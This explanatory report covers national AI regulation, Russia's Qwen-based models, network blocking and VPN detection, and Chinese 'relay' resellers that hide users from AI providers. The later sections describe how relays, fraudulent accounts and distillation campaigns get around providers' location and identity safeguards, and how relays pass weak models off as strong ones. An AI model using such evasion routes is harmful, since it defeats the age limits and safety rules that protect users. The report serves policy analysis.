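Without the second category, few Russian models would qualify. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that the independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main ones and concluded that those of Yandex, T-Bank, the phone operator MTS and the retailer Wildberries were all built on Qwen. The exception was GigaChat, from the state-run bank Sber. Yandex says that starting from Qwen's weights cut its training time roughly tenfold.

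Russia's first AI law is only partly in force. Its general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the rules on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027. Organisations using other models by then can keep them until 1 September 2032, even in sectors where Russian models become compulsory, as long as the data stays in Russia. There are no penalties yet, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

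In late November 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published draft rules for awarding the two statuses. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would test the model, the security agencies would have to agree, and a government commission would decide. The developer of a national model would also have to show that it can freely retrain the model and change its functions, according to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026).

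The developer would disclose the model's architecture and size, prove that the servers are in Russia, and give the laboratory unlimited access through the API. The laboratory would compare the model's answers with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as judges. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports that the laboratory would publish the test questions and update them no more than once a year. A developer could train its model on the published questions, so a good score would be weak evidence of how the model handles new ones.

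Russian officials have not decided where Russian AI models will be compulsory. The digital ministry wants to require them in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure, with exceptions, and to let organisations run an open foreign model alongside a sovereign one. Large companies object that free foreign models are sometimes better. Antipov (2026) reports in *Российский ИИ по обязанности. Минцифры назвало четыре сферы, где хочет ужесточить правила* that the minister, Maksut Shadayev, expects at least two sovereign models and a few national ones to be registered in spring 2027.

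If the plan works, Russia will control the companies, the data, the servers and its own copies of the weights, which Alibaba cannot switch off. But Russia has no say in what Alibaba taught the model before releasing it, and retraining may not remove all of it. Russia also cannot make Alibaba publish the next version, and Chinese officials have discussed limiting such releases.

### What stays abroad

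A model in a local data centre still depends on the company that made it for updates. If the updates stop, the installed model keeps working, but its safeguards do not improve as people find new ways around them. If they continue, a new version may behave differently from the one the regulator tested. The state could order the local operator not to install updates until the tests have been repeated, but its hospitals, for example, would then run older software than users elsewhere, including during the weeks when a security fix was waiting for approval.

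Technical support often comes from abroad as well, even for the most sensitive customers. ProPublica, an American investigative outlet, reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. American "escorts" with security clearances typed the engineers' commands but often lacked the expertise to judge them. Microsoft ended the practice within days of the report. If the Pentagon overlooked this, a health ministry with a small IT staff probably would too.

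A foreign provider also remains subject to its home state's law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it possesses or controls, wherever the server is. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

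A local operator protects data better than local servers do, because an American order has less legal reach over data that an independent non-American company controls. Encryption keys held by the customer also help protect stored files. Neither measure guarantees that the service will continue.

In July 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft cut off the company's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States, where Microsoft is based, had imposed such sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. An Indian court could put pressure on Microsoft because it has a large business in India.

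Local hosting would not have helped much against the American directive of June 2026 either. Companies that used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access along with its direct customers, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, as Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey explain in *Sovereign by necessity*. A French company whose requests went to a data centre in Paris would have lost access just like one whose requests went to Virginia.

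### Foreign law in a local data centre

Saudi Arabia has proposed separating location from legal control on purpose. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which the communications regulator put out for consultation in April 2025, would allow three kinds of data centre where foreign law governs some or all of the data:

- In a private hub, a foreign government keeps its own data and systems under an agreement with Saudi Arabia, with protections similar to an embassy's.
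- In an extended hub, a company runs the centre, and the law of the foreign country that signed the agreement applies.
- In a virtual hub, an ordinary provider hosts its customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi courts help to enforce that state's orders.

Estonia already has something like the first kind. It keeps backup copies of important state records in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that gives the premises immunity from search.

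The Saudi draft is designed to attract business. A foreign bank may hesitate to put its customers' data where Saudi police could demand it, so Saudi Arabia would promise by law that they will not. This is the opposite of a localization rule, because the host gives up part of its jurisdiction in return for investment.

By renting such a hub, a country like Kenya could apply its own law to a data centre that it could not afford to build. But the building, power supply and network cables would be in Saudi Arabia, so Kenya would depend on the Saudi government to keep its promise. It would also depend on the US government, because the chips would probably be American. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Saudi Arabia's AI programme as still subject to American technology rules. A hub agreement alone would not give Kenya a licence to the model's weights.

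### Running a model and training one

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that states should separate control over running models from control over training them, because they can afford only the first. They expect a single training run for a leading model to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 processors, the usual scale for such work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts.

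By one estimate, running a capable model for the government and critical infrastructure costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and testing models independently and training people to operate them costs tens of millions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they don't cover providing a model to the general public. A state that spent the money would have a model for its tax office and power grid, but students would still use whichever chatbot they liked.

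National data centres do not by themselves end foreign dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 percent of national AI projects had a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners were American.

Small countries also pay more for each answer. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 processors. If each costs $2 an hour, the set costs about $1.1 million a year (64 × $2 × 8,760 hours), however busy it is. If the set could produce 100 million answers a year, each would cost about 1 cent at full load, but a country that needed only 10 million would pay about 11 cents for each.

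Earlier research on data localization found costs of the same kind. Leviathan Security Group, a consultancy, estimated in 2015 that in many countries, companies forced to use local data centres would pay 30 to 60 percent more for computing. In *The Costs of Data Localisation*, Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues (2014) estimated that data rules adopted or proposed in six countries and the EU would reduce economic output by amounts ranging from 0.1 percent in India to 1.7 percent in Vietnam. They worked for ECIPE, a think tank that favours free trade, and their model counted lost productivity but not the value of a service that stays available after a foreign company leaves. Both studies also predate today's AI services, so they are better evidence that localization has costs than of how large those costs are.

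A state can limit the expense by localizing only what it cannot do without. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They want the weights stored locally, with enough processors to run them, because a foreign government can close a download site as easily as an API. They also recommend regularly switching to the fallback as a test. For example, a hospital in Nairobi that uses its local model one day a month will learn which tasks that model does badly while the better one is still available.

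## How well do national network blocks work, and what do VPNs do to them?

When a provider ignores a country's rules and keeps its servers abroad, the government can still order domestic network operators to block the service. It can do this without the provider's help or access to the text of users' questions. But blocking a service doesn't make it safer, so a block serves a safety rule only if the provider returns and complies or users switch to a service that does.

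### How operators block a service

The cheapest method is for the operator to refuse to look up a domain name on the state's list, or to return a false address for it. This stops people who use the operator's default settings, but not devices that look names up elsewhere. It can only block a whole domain name, so a government that blocked x.com to get rid of Grok would also block the social network. Blocking the domain name of a provider's API would break every local app built on that provider's models, including a compliant bank's chatbot.

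Careless blocklists block more harmless sites by mistake. Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *How Great is the Great Firewall?*, tested about 411 million domain names a day against China's filter over nine months. They found roughly 311,000 censored domains, and about 41,000 of these were harmless sites whose names happened to contain a blocked name.

Operators can also drop all traffic to a server's numeric address, whichever directory the phone used. But thousands of unrelated sites can share one address, and a service can move to new addresses quickly. Russia ran into both problems in April 2018, when Telegram, a messaging app, moved between Amazon's and Google's clouds to escape a block. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked more than 15 million addresses, which broke unrelated shops and online services while Telegram largely kept working. The regulator lifted the block in June 2020.

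A more precise filter looks for the site's name as a connection opens. Because many sites share an address, a phone normally sends the name of the site it is trying to reach in its first message, before encryption starts. Operators' equipment can then cut only the connections that carry a listed name. Errors come from sloppy matching. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor slowed down Twitter by looking for "t.co", the name of its link-shortening service, and also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com, which contain the same characters. Some browsers can now encrypt the site's name too. In 2020 China began cutting connections that did this, including connections to harmless sites.

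None of these filters can separate one page from another on an encrypted site. In August 2015 Roskomnadzor wanted to block one Russian Wikipedia article about a drug, and some operators blocked the whole encyclopedia. For the same reason, a network operator cannot block requests to a chatbot for sexual images while letting homework questions through.

Traffic inspection recognises an app by the size, timing and order of its packets, even if the address and name don't identify it. It can catch a service that keeps changing its address, and it lets the state slow a service down instead of cutting it off. It also affects other traffic with similar patterns.

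A government can also restrict an app without network equipment by having app stores remove it. Removal stops most new installations on phones registered in the country. The website stays open and existing copies keep working, though their owners may miss security updates. India used this method in June 2026, when it restricted Telegram for a week over an alleged leak of exam answers. The app was back in Google's store on 23 June, according to CNews' *Telegram снова появился в Google Play в Индии после временной блокировки* (2026).

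### How a state recognises a VPN

A VPN gets past most network blocks because the network operator sees only a connection to the VPN's server. A state that wants its blocks to work has to find and block VPNs too.

A censor can block addresses that belong to known VPN services. It can get them from lists that companies compile, or sign up as a customer and note the addresses it receives. These lists go out of date, and an address that once served a VPN may later belong to an ordinary business. Inspection equipment can also recognise the messages that standard VPN software sends when it opens a connection, but banks and hospitals use the same software to connect their staff, so blocking it would disrupt them too.

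Some VPNs disguise their traffic as random data. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, found that in November 2021 China began blocking connections that did not resemble any common kind of traffic. They reconstructed the rule, tested it on a university's real traffic, and estimated that it would wrongly block about 0.6 percent of ordinary connections, or six a day for a phone that opened 1,000. China apparently considered this too much wrongful blocking to apply the rule everywhere, since it limited the rule to certain foreign data centres and blocked only about a quarter of the suspect connections.

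A censor can also contact a suspected VPN server and check whether it responds like one. This reduces false alarms because an ordinary web server will usually respond differently.

### Why states license, slow or ban VPNs

Businesses need encrypted links between offices, so few governments want to ban VPNs altogether. China requires VPNs to be licensed. Companies can lease approved cross-border lines from state telecoms operators, and selling an unapproved VPN is an offence. In 2017 Apple removed unlicensed VPN apps from its Chinese store, and a court in southern China sentenced a VPN seller, Wu Xiangyang, to five and a half years in prison.

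Russia's law of November 2017 allowed VPNs to operate if they blocked the sites that Russia blocked, and ordered network operators to cut off any VPN that refused, according to *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) by Meduza, an independent Russian outlet. Meduza also reports that a 2019 law made every operator install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls directly. The state therefore no longer has to wait for a few thousand operators to update their own blocklists.

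Slowing a service down has a political advantage over cutting it off, because users may blame the app or their phone, and many will give up before they conclude that the government is responsible. Raising prices works in a similar way. Meduza reported in October 2026 that Russia's digital ministry wanted to make mobile internet much more expensive for VPN users.

Democracies have mostly targeted particular uses of VPNs. When Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024, it threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach the site. In May 2025 a Paris court ordered several large VPN companies to block pirate sports sites, as internet providers already had to. Utah passed a law aimed at VPNs but postponed it until September 2026 after Pornhub's owner, Aylo, challenged it in court, according to PC Gamer's *Many people want to use VPNs for privacy*.

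### China blocks foreign AI from both sides

China's 2023 rules on generative AI include a clause for services that never apply for approval. Under Article 20, if a service offered from abroad breaks Chinese law, the internet regulator notifies other agencies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it. In practice, they block it with the filter described above. China had already been blocking foreign websites for two decades, so the clause added a legal basis more than a new ability.

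The effect of China's filter is hard to isolate because foreign AI companies also keep Chinese users out. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and since July 2024 it has also refused API traffic from there. A Chinese student who wants ChatGPT has to get past both the state's filter and OpenAI's. The same student can easily open DeepSeek or Qwen, and this probably does as much as the filter to keep the number of evaders down.

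Few countries could copy China's filter. China built it while its internet was young, and domestic companies grew up behind it. A country whose people already use foreign services every day would have to take those services away, as Russia did in 2026.

### Russia takes away two messengers

WhatsApp had about 100 million Russian users, by its own count, when Russia moved to block it in February 2026. Sobhan's *Russia moves to block WhatsApp, pushes state-backed rival* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the authorities had removed the app from the regulator's version of the internet's directory. The regulator began slowing Telegram the same month. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that by early April only 5 percent of attempts to use Telegram without a VPN succeeded. OSW estimates that at least 40 percent of Russians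 use VPNs.

The available user figures seem to contradict each other:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, people a day | about 45 million (January 2026) | 25.6 million (May 2026) |
| Telegram, people a day | about 79 million (January 2026) | 40.2 million (May 2026) |
| Max, the state-backed rival, people a day | about 50 million (January 2026) | 68.6 million (May 2026) |
| WhatsApp, people a month on Android | 82 million (September 2025) | 57.9 million (September 2026) |
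| Telegram, people a month on Android | 91 million (September 2025) | 114 million (September 2026) |

The daily figures come from Antipov (2026), *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*, and the January numbers were calculated from the percentage changes. The monthly figures come from CNews (2026), *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх*. A different firm produced each set. The figure of 114 million Android users looks high for a country of about 146 million people, so some people with two phones may be counted twice. January is also a poor baseline because restrictions had already begun.

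Even so, the two sets can both be roughly right. Someone who used to check Telegram thirty times a day and now switches on a VPN twice a week drops out of most daily counts but stays in the monthly one. The dates also differ, since May was only weeks after the strictest blocking and many people had regained access by September. WhatsApp's monthly audience grew in July and August, for the first time in a year. The block seems to have broken a habit for tens of millions of people without cutting most of them off completely.

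The block worked least well on the people the government most wanted to stop. In the second half of March, pro-government channels on Telegram lost about 40 percent of their views, while opposition channels lost only 17 percent, according to Novaya Gazeta figures cited by OSW. Opposition readers were more likely to have a VPN already. Blocking any service will have this effect if the least motivated users leave first, so a safety regulator should expect people who want a chatbot's help with a weapon to be more likely to get around a block than people who want a recipe.

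The Russian government then targeted VPNs. In mid-April more than 20 domestic sites, including the state services portal, Sberbank and the shopping sites Ozon and Wildberries, began restricting visitors who connected through one. A site can recognise many VPN addresses without inspecting any traffic, and people who must turn a VPN off to pay a bill and on again to read a message will turn it back on less often. Businesses also reported harm from the internet restrictions. In a survey by Russia's main business lobby, 85 percent of companies called the effects "critical" or "significant".

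Russia blocked VPN servers faster in the autumn. Ten VPN services reported tighter restrictions in the week after the September elections, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). In *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки* (2026), Antipov summarises an analysis of about 1.3 million chat messages that VPN server administrators wrote over 15 months. One administrator lost 19 IP addresses in one minute on 5 November. Another administrator's first server lasted more than a year, the next two lasted about 40 days each, and the fourth lasted four days.

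These are complaints from one professional community, and the analysis included no network measurements. The day with the highest share of complaints, 15 August, involved a suspected cooling failure in a foreign data centre. Separate tests by the Red Atlas project found collateral damage in late November. Connections to foreign servers broke off on part of the mobile network of MTS, a large operator. The affected servers included Akamai delivery servers that handle Apple and Microsoft domains. Another part of MTS's network and the network of its rival MegaFon did not have this problem.

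Russia plans to spend a record 60 billion roubles (roughly $770 million) on traffic filtering over the next three years. Users have adapted by keeping several VPNs at once and sharing access with relatives, according to Antipov's *VPN как коммунальный платёж* (2026). Russia has not stopped people from evading its blocks, but it has made evasion a regular chore, which a smaller country without central filtering equipment could not easily do.

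### Blocking by court or regulator

Democracies block sites too, mostly for piracy, gambling and child abuse images. A British court first ordered an internet provider to block a pirate site in 2011. The orders usually name particular sites, and they can be appealed. The main weakness is that blocks are less accurate when officials rush.

Italy's Piracy Shield has blocked legitimate sites along with pirate streams. Since February 2024, owners of sports rights have entered the IP addresses and domain names of pirate streams into a platform run by the communications regulator, AGCOM. Internet providers must block each entry within 30 minutes, because a football stream is worth little after the match. No judge reviews the entries first. In February 2024 the system blocked a Cloudflare address, which took many unrelated sites offline. In October 2024 it blocked a domain that Google Drive uses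 for downloads, and Italians could not download their own files for hours. *90th Minute* (Sommese et al., 2025) found hundreds of legitimate websites in a leaked copy of the blocking list, and some of their owners seemed not to know.

AGCOM also wanted Cloudflare to apply the blocks in its public DNS service, which people use worldwide, and in January 2026 it fined the company more than €14 million for refusing. Spain's blocks have also hit unrelated sites since early 2025, when internet providers acting on a court order began blocking shared Cloudflare addresses on match days.

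An AI regulator could avoid most of these errors because a chatbot that breaks the rules will still be online days later. The regulator therefore has time to check who else uses an address, warn the provider and publish the order.

A Brazilian court blocked X because the company had closed its office in the country and refused to name a legal representative. In mid-September, many Brazilians could use X again without a VPN because the company had moved its traffic to Cloudflare and the old address blocks no longer covered it. The regulator restored the block with Cloudflare's help. X then named a representative and paid its fines, and the court lifted the block on 8 October, after about 39 days. Many Brazilians had used VPNs in the meantime, but X still lost most of its audience and advertising in a large market, so a block can pressure a company to comply even when many people get around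 it.

### Britain's age checks

Britain has required pornography sites to check the age of British visitors since 25 July 2025, rather than blocking connections. Visitors who appear to be abroad don't see the check. Daily use of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 people before that date to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 in November, reversing two-thirds of the increase, The Independent (2025) reported from the regulator's figures. The figures rest on estimates by Apptopia, an app-analytics company, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*, so they are more reliable for the trend than for the exact number of users.

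Visits to pornography sites fell by much more than the spike in VPN use might suggest. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found from traffic estimates for about 21,000 adult sites that daily visitors were down by roughly a third by January 2026. Visitor numbers fell sharply at sites that introduced checks and held steady at those that never did. The estimates don't count people whose VPN was already running when they opened a site, so they overstate the fall. But surveys also indicate a decline, and nearly half of the adults in one said they watched less.

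Children more often used easier methods than VPNs to avoid age checks. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 for the British government, found that 26 percent had used a VPN. Seven percent had used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games, while 24 percent had got past an age check by posing as someone else, often by typing a false date of birth. More than half had picked a site because it had no check or a weak one. Children may not admit everything in a survey that a parent has handed them, but Ofcom's tracking of actual browsing also found that almost half of the pornography sites children visited had no check.

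The UK government concluded that VPNs were not the main gap. *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government dropped the idea of restricting them, and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, cited their "legitimate privacy and security uses". Sites without checks are a harder problem. Ofcom reports that the number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January, as sites without them have gained visitors.

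### What people do when access gets harder

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities who had never had uncensored internet access. They gave some of the students a free tool for getting past the filter and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of those students never activated it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news. Other students got the tool along with newsletters, and were paid to take quizzes that sent them to such sites. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and some later paid for access themselves. Most students had therefore stayed away because they did not know what the sites offered, not because of the cost.

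China's sudden block of Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, led many of its users to other blocked sites. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, tracked posts, app rankings and visits to those sites. One VPN app rose from below 1,000th place in the Chinese iPhone store to sixth within two days. Instagram lost roughly half of its activity in mainland China, but millions of people got VPNs, and many went on to join Twitter and Facebook and to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia. The block therefore exposed people with no particular interest in politics to material that the filter had kept from them for years.

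In the United States, age-check laws pushed people to sites that didn't comply. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared Google searches in states that passed such laws with a weighted average of states that had not. Three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub, the largest site to comply, were down 51 percent. Searches for XVideos, the largest that didn't, were up 48 percent, and searches for VPNs were up 24 percent. Searches don't show whether people visited the sites, but the pattern matches what Ofcom later measured in Britain.

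OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023, after an order from the privacy regulator. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while searches for VPNs and use of the anonymity network Tor rose. The drop is a poor measure of dependence on ChatGPT, because in a later paper covering more than 36,000 users, the same two economists found that less experienced Italian programmers had produced more and better code during the ban, and that experienced ones had slowed down only on routine tasks. The evidence that people quickly evaded the block has held up better than the evidence that they lost work.

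In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao and colleagues compared scientists' use of ChatGPT in countries that OpenAI does not serve, such as China and Russia, with use elsewhere. They trained a classifier on words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to preprints (papers posted before publication). By August 2023 they detected ChatGPT in about 12.6 percent of preprints, and use was 7.7 percent higher in the restricted countries. The gap appeared before China had a major legal chatbot of its own. Some of it may reflect greater demand, since researchers who write in a second language gain more from such a tool. Among Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was still higher where ChatGPT was restricted. Scientists are unusual, though, in having technical skills, foreign colleagues and a strong reason to polish their English.

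These two studies describe 2023, when ChatGPT had been available in Italy for four months and had few serious rivals. The Russian and British figures from 2025 and 2026 are much larger, but they are for messaging apps and pornography. Nobody has yet measured the effects of a sudden national block of a leading chatbot on a population that relies on it as people do now.

### Which case does a leading AI model resemble?

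The studies disagree less than they seem to, because the people in them had lost different things. Let B be what the blocked service is worth to someone, S what the best permitted substitute is worth, and K the money, effort and risk of using a VPN. The person will evade the block if

B − S > K

Students in Beijing could get around the block with almost no money or effort, but most saw no value in the blocked news, so they had little to gain. Instagram's users had friends and photographs there that no other app could replace. Pornhub's visitors valued what they lost but could find nearly the same thing with a single search. Scientists in China in 2023 had no good legal substitute for ChatGPT, and many already had the means to reach it.

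People use chatbots out of habit, as they do Instagram and Telegram. In Britain, eight in ten children and about two-thirds of adults now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Unlike a messenger, a chatbot is just as useful if none of one's friends are on it, so someone can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini in a minute and lose little except stored conversations.

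If a country blocks one provider and leaves its rivals open, the closest precedent is the American and British age checks on pornography sites. A casual user who values the blocked model at $10 a month and the next best at $9 would not pay $5 for a VPN, but a programmer who values them at $200 and $150 would. Most people will switch to a rival, a minority with demanding work will use VPNs, and the block will hurt the provider. The risk is that people switch to a service with weaker safeguards, as they did to pornography sites without checks.

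If a country blocks all the leading foreign models at once and has no good one of its own, S falls sharply and the result resembles the blocks of Instagram in 2014 or Telegram in 2026. Students, programmers and office workers would learn to use VPNs within days and would probably keep them. This is the stronger reason for a small state to act against one provider at a time.

A VPN installed to get around one block also weakens unrelated rules. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports that Instagram and Discord, which Russia had blocked years earlier, were gaining users there in the first half of 2026. This is likely because people who got a VPN for Telegram found that it opened everything else too. VPNs would weaken a country's AI rules in the same way. A student in Nairobi who leaves a VPN running to reach one blocked chatbot appears to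 every other chatbot provider to be in Amsterdam, so the providers that apply Kenya's age limits and filters no longer apply them to that student.

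## What happens when resellers hide the user from the provider?

A VPN changes where a user appears to be, but the user still logs in with their own account. A relay replaces the account as well. It forwards the user's questions to the provider under an account that belongs to the relay or to somebody else, so the provider applies its country rules and identity checks to the wrong person.

Suppose Kenya set a minimum age for some chatbot features, and a 15-year-old in Nairobi wanted to use them. If the student used a VPN, they would appear to be in Amsterdam, but the provider could still see the date of birth on their account. If they used a reseller's relay, the provider might instead see the account of an adult subscriber in Ohio who had passed every check.

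| | Direct connection | VPN | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user appears to be | Nairobi | The VPN's server | The relay's server |
| Whose age, card and documents the provider holds | The student's | The student's | The account holder's |
| If the provider closes the account | The student loses access | The student loses access | The relay can switch to another account |
| Whether the middleman can read the text | No middleman | No | Yes |

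A VPN company cannot read a user's questions, because the connection stays encrypted all the way to the provider, but a relay has to read each question to write its own request.

Some resellers operate openly, such as OpenRouter, an American company that sells access to more than 400 models for a 5 percent fee and discloses how it routes requests. The problem comes from services that conceal both their customers and their suppliers.

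### How many relays there are

Most of the evidence comes from China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models and where people call relays "transfer stations". Team Cymru, a company that sells data on internet threats, confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000 (Markovic, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, 2026). The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no company hosted more than about 11 percent of them, so shutting them down would require hundreds of companies to cooperate. Nearly all of these relays ran one of two free programs by the same developer.

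The company also examined traffic from more than 4,000 network addresses in mainland China and Hong Kong to a group of 304 relays in the United States. These addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days in late August, an average of up to 3.5 gigabytes each. That is far more than a person could type, so much of it probably came from coding tools and other software that sends whole files.

The researchers could not tell how many people use relays, since one relay may serve a small team and another may serve thousands of customers. The later total may reflect a longer search as well as growth. The researchers also could not read any questions or answers. They found 17 relays that sent Anthropic's API 58 times as much data as they received, which could mean that someone was extracting answers in bulk, but a coding assistant that resends a long project for each short reply would produce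 the same pattern.

### Cheaper than the official service

Tom's Hardware reported that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found relays selling access to Anthropic's Claude for as little as 10 percent of the official price. *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (Meng, 2026), an article in China Newsweek, describes an advertisement at 7 percent and quotes an operator who had seen rivals charge 3 percent. The operator thought anyone charging less than 10 percent was almost certainly using illicit supply.

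Relays can charge so little because they share subscriptions among dozens of people, collect free allowances in bulk or use stolen card details. Some overstate how much a customer has used. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told Meng that some also sell their customers' conversations to AI developers as training data.

In the previous section, people evaded a block if the benefit exceeded K, the cost of evading it. A VPN adds to a user's costs, but a relay that sells $20 worth of use for $2 makes K negative. People then have a reason to use the relay even if no rule is in their way, so a safety rule no longer covers some people who only wanted a lower price.

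Starting a relay costs 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700), according to the operator who told Meng about the 3 percent price. One factory worker with no programming background took in 1,000 to 10,000 yuan a day. An occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude (*How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Other businesses supply the sellers. The more popular relay program listed 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sold access through relays, seven that sold connections through home internet addresses and two that sold AI accounts.

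### Both governments' rules fail

In a statement quoted by Commsrisk, Anthropic said that AI labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so checking accounts one at a time might not reveal anything unusual. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

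In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), lists transfer stations among the ways these companies evaded geographic limits and safeguards. The American companies and their government have a commercial interest in this account. Qian argues that the account also leaves out most of the market, which serves ordinary developers who want a better model.

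The same transaction also bypasses China's own rules, because a relay can offer Claude or GPT without the tests and filing that China requires of public chatbots. Shao says there is no fully lawful way to resell these models in mainland China, however the seller packages them.

Chinese officials also worry about data leaving the country. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. A company that sends its engineers' code to an American model in order to copy the model also gives that code to an American company.

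### China's action against sellers

On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security published a warning about relays, as the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险* (2026). The ministry said some relays kept and resold users' data, passed off weak models as strong ones, planted malicious code, or sent data abroad without the required security assessment. It told people to choose authorised platforms and remove sensitive details from their questions.

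The ministry did not ban relays in its warning, and it acknowledged that they filled a gap in the market. It distinguished legitimate operators from unreliable ones, as Jiang notes in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026). Many relays also sell Chinese models, so a complete ban would have affected lawful business too.

Police had already detained a Shanghai operator known as "Guapi" for 37 days on suspicion of illegally obtaining access to models. In May Guapi, by then on bail, announced the closure of a relay. Guapi expected a conviction and could not refund customers' balances. Other operators shut down after reading the announcement. Suppliers began to demand an internet business licence from anyone who wanted to resell for them. To get one, a reseller needs a registered company with capital of at least 1 million yuan (about $140,000).

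According to Shao, Chinese law may treat bypassing a foreign platform's login and location checks as intrusion into a computer system. A medium-sized operator could face three to seven years in prison. If Chinese police enforced the law this way, they would be protecting an American company's controls, although the two governments are not known to be cooperating on this.

Supply seems to have fallen, but nobody has measured it well. *AI中转站的生死一梦* (脑极体, 2026), an article on the business site TMTPost, gives a rough estimate from people in the trade that 60 to 70 percent of the relays people could find online disappeared within three months of May. It also cites a security team that revisited a group of relays after six months and found that more than 70 percent of the domains no longer opened.

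Relays close often even without a police crackdown. If 70 percent disappear in six months at a steady rate, about 45 percent would disappear in three. The crackdown might then explain 15 to 25 percentage points of the reported fall, or less, since many relays reopen under new names. If the six months overlapped with the crackdown, the 70 percent figure would overstate normal turnover, and the crackdown would explain more of the fall.

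The reseller market survived. Team Cymru's traffic figures date from late August, and in November *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) still described a network of resellers selling American models to China.

### Models sold under a false name

A relay's customers cannot see which model answers them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code behind research papers and found 17 relays, which they call shadow APIs, in 187 papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 relays.

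The team then bought access to eight models from each of three popular relays and tried to identify each model from its answers to a set of test questions. In 11 of the 24 cases (46 percent), the answers matched a model other than the one advertised. The identification software wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services in a controlled trial, so its errors would explain about one of the 11 mismatches. One mismatch seemed to favor the customer, because a relay that advertised GPT-5-mini seemed to supply the stronger GPT-5. But two relays that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China.

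Customers could get poor results even from a correctly named model. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three relays, but it answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly through them, against 84 percent through Google's own API. The team suspects that the relays had cut the model's reasoning to save money. They also found no link between a relay's price and how much accuracy it lost, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest one.

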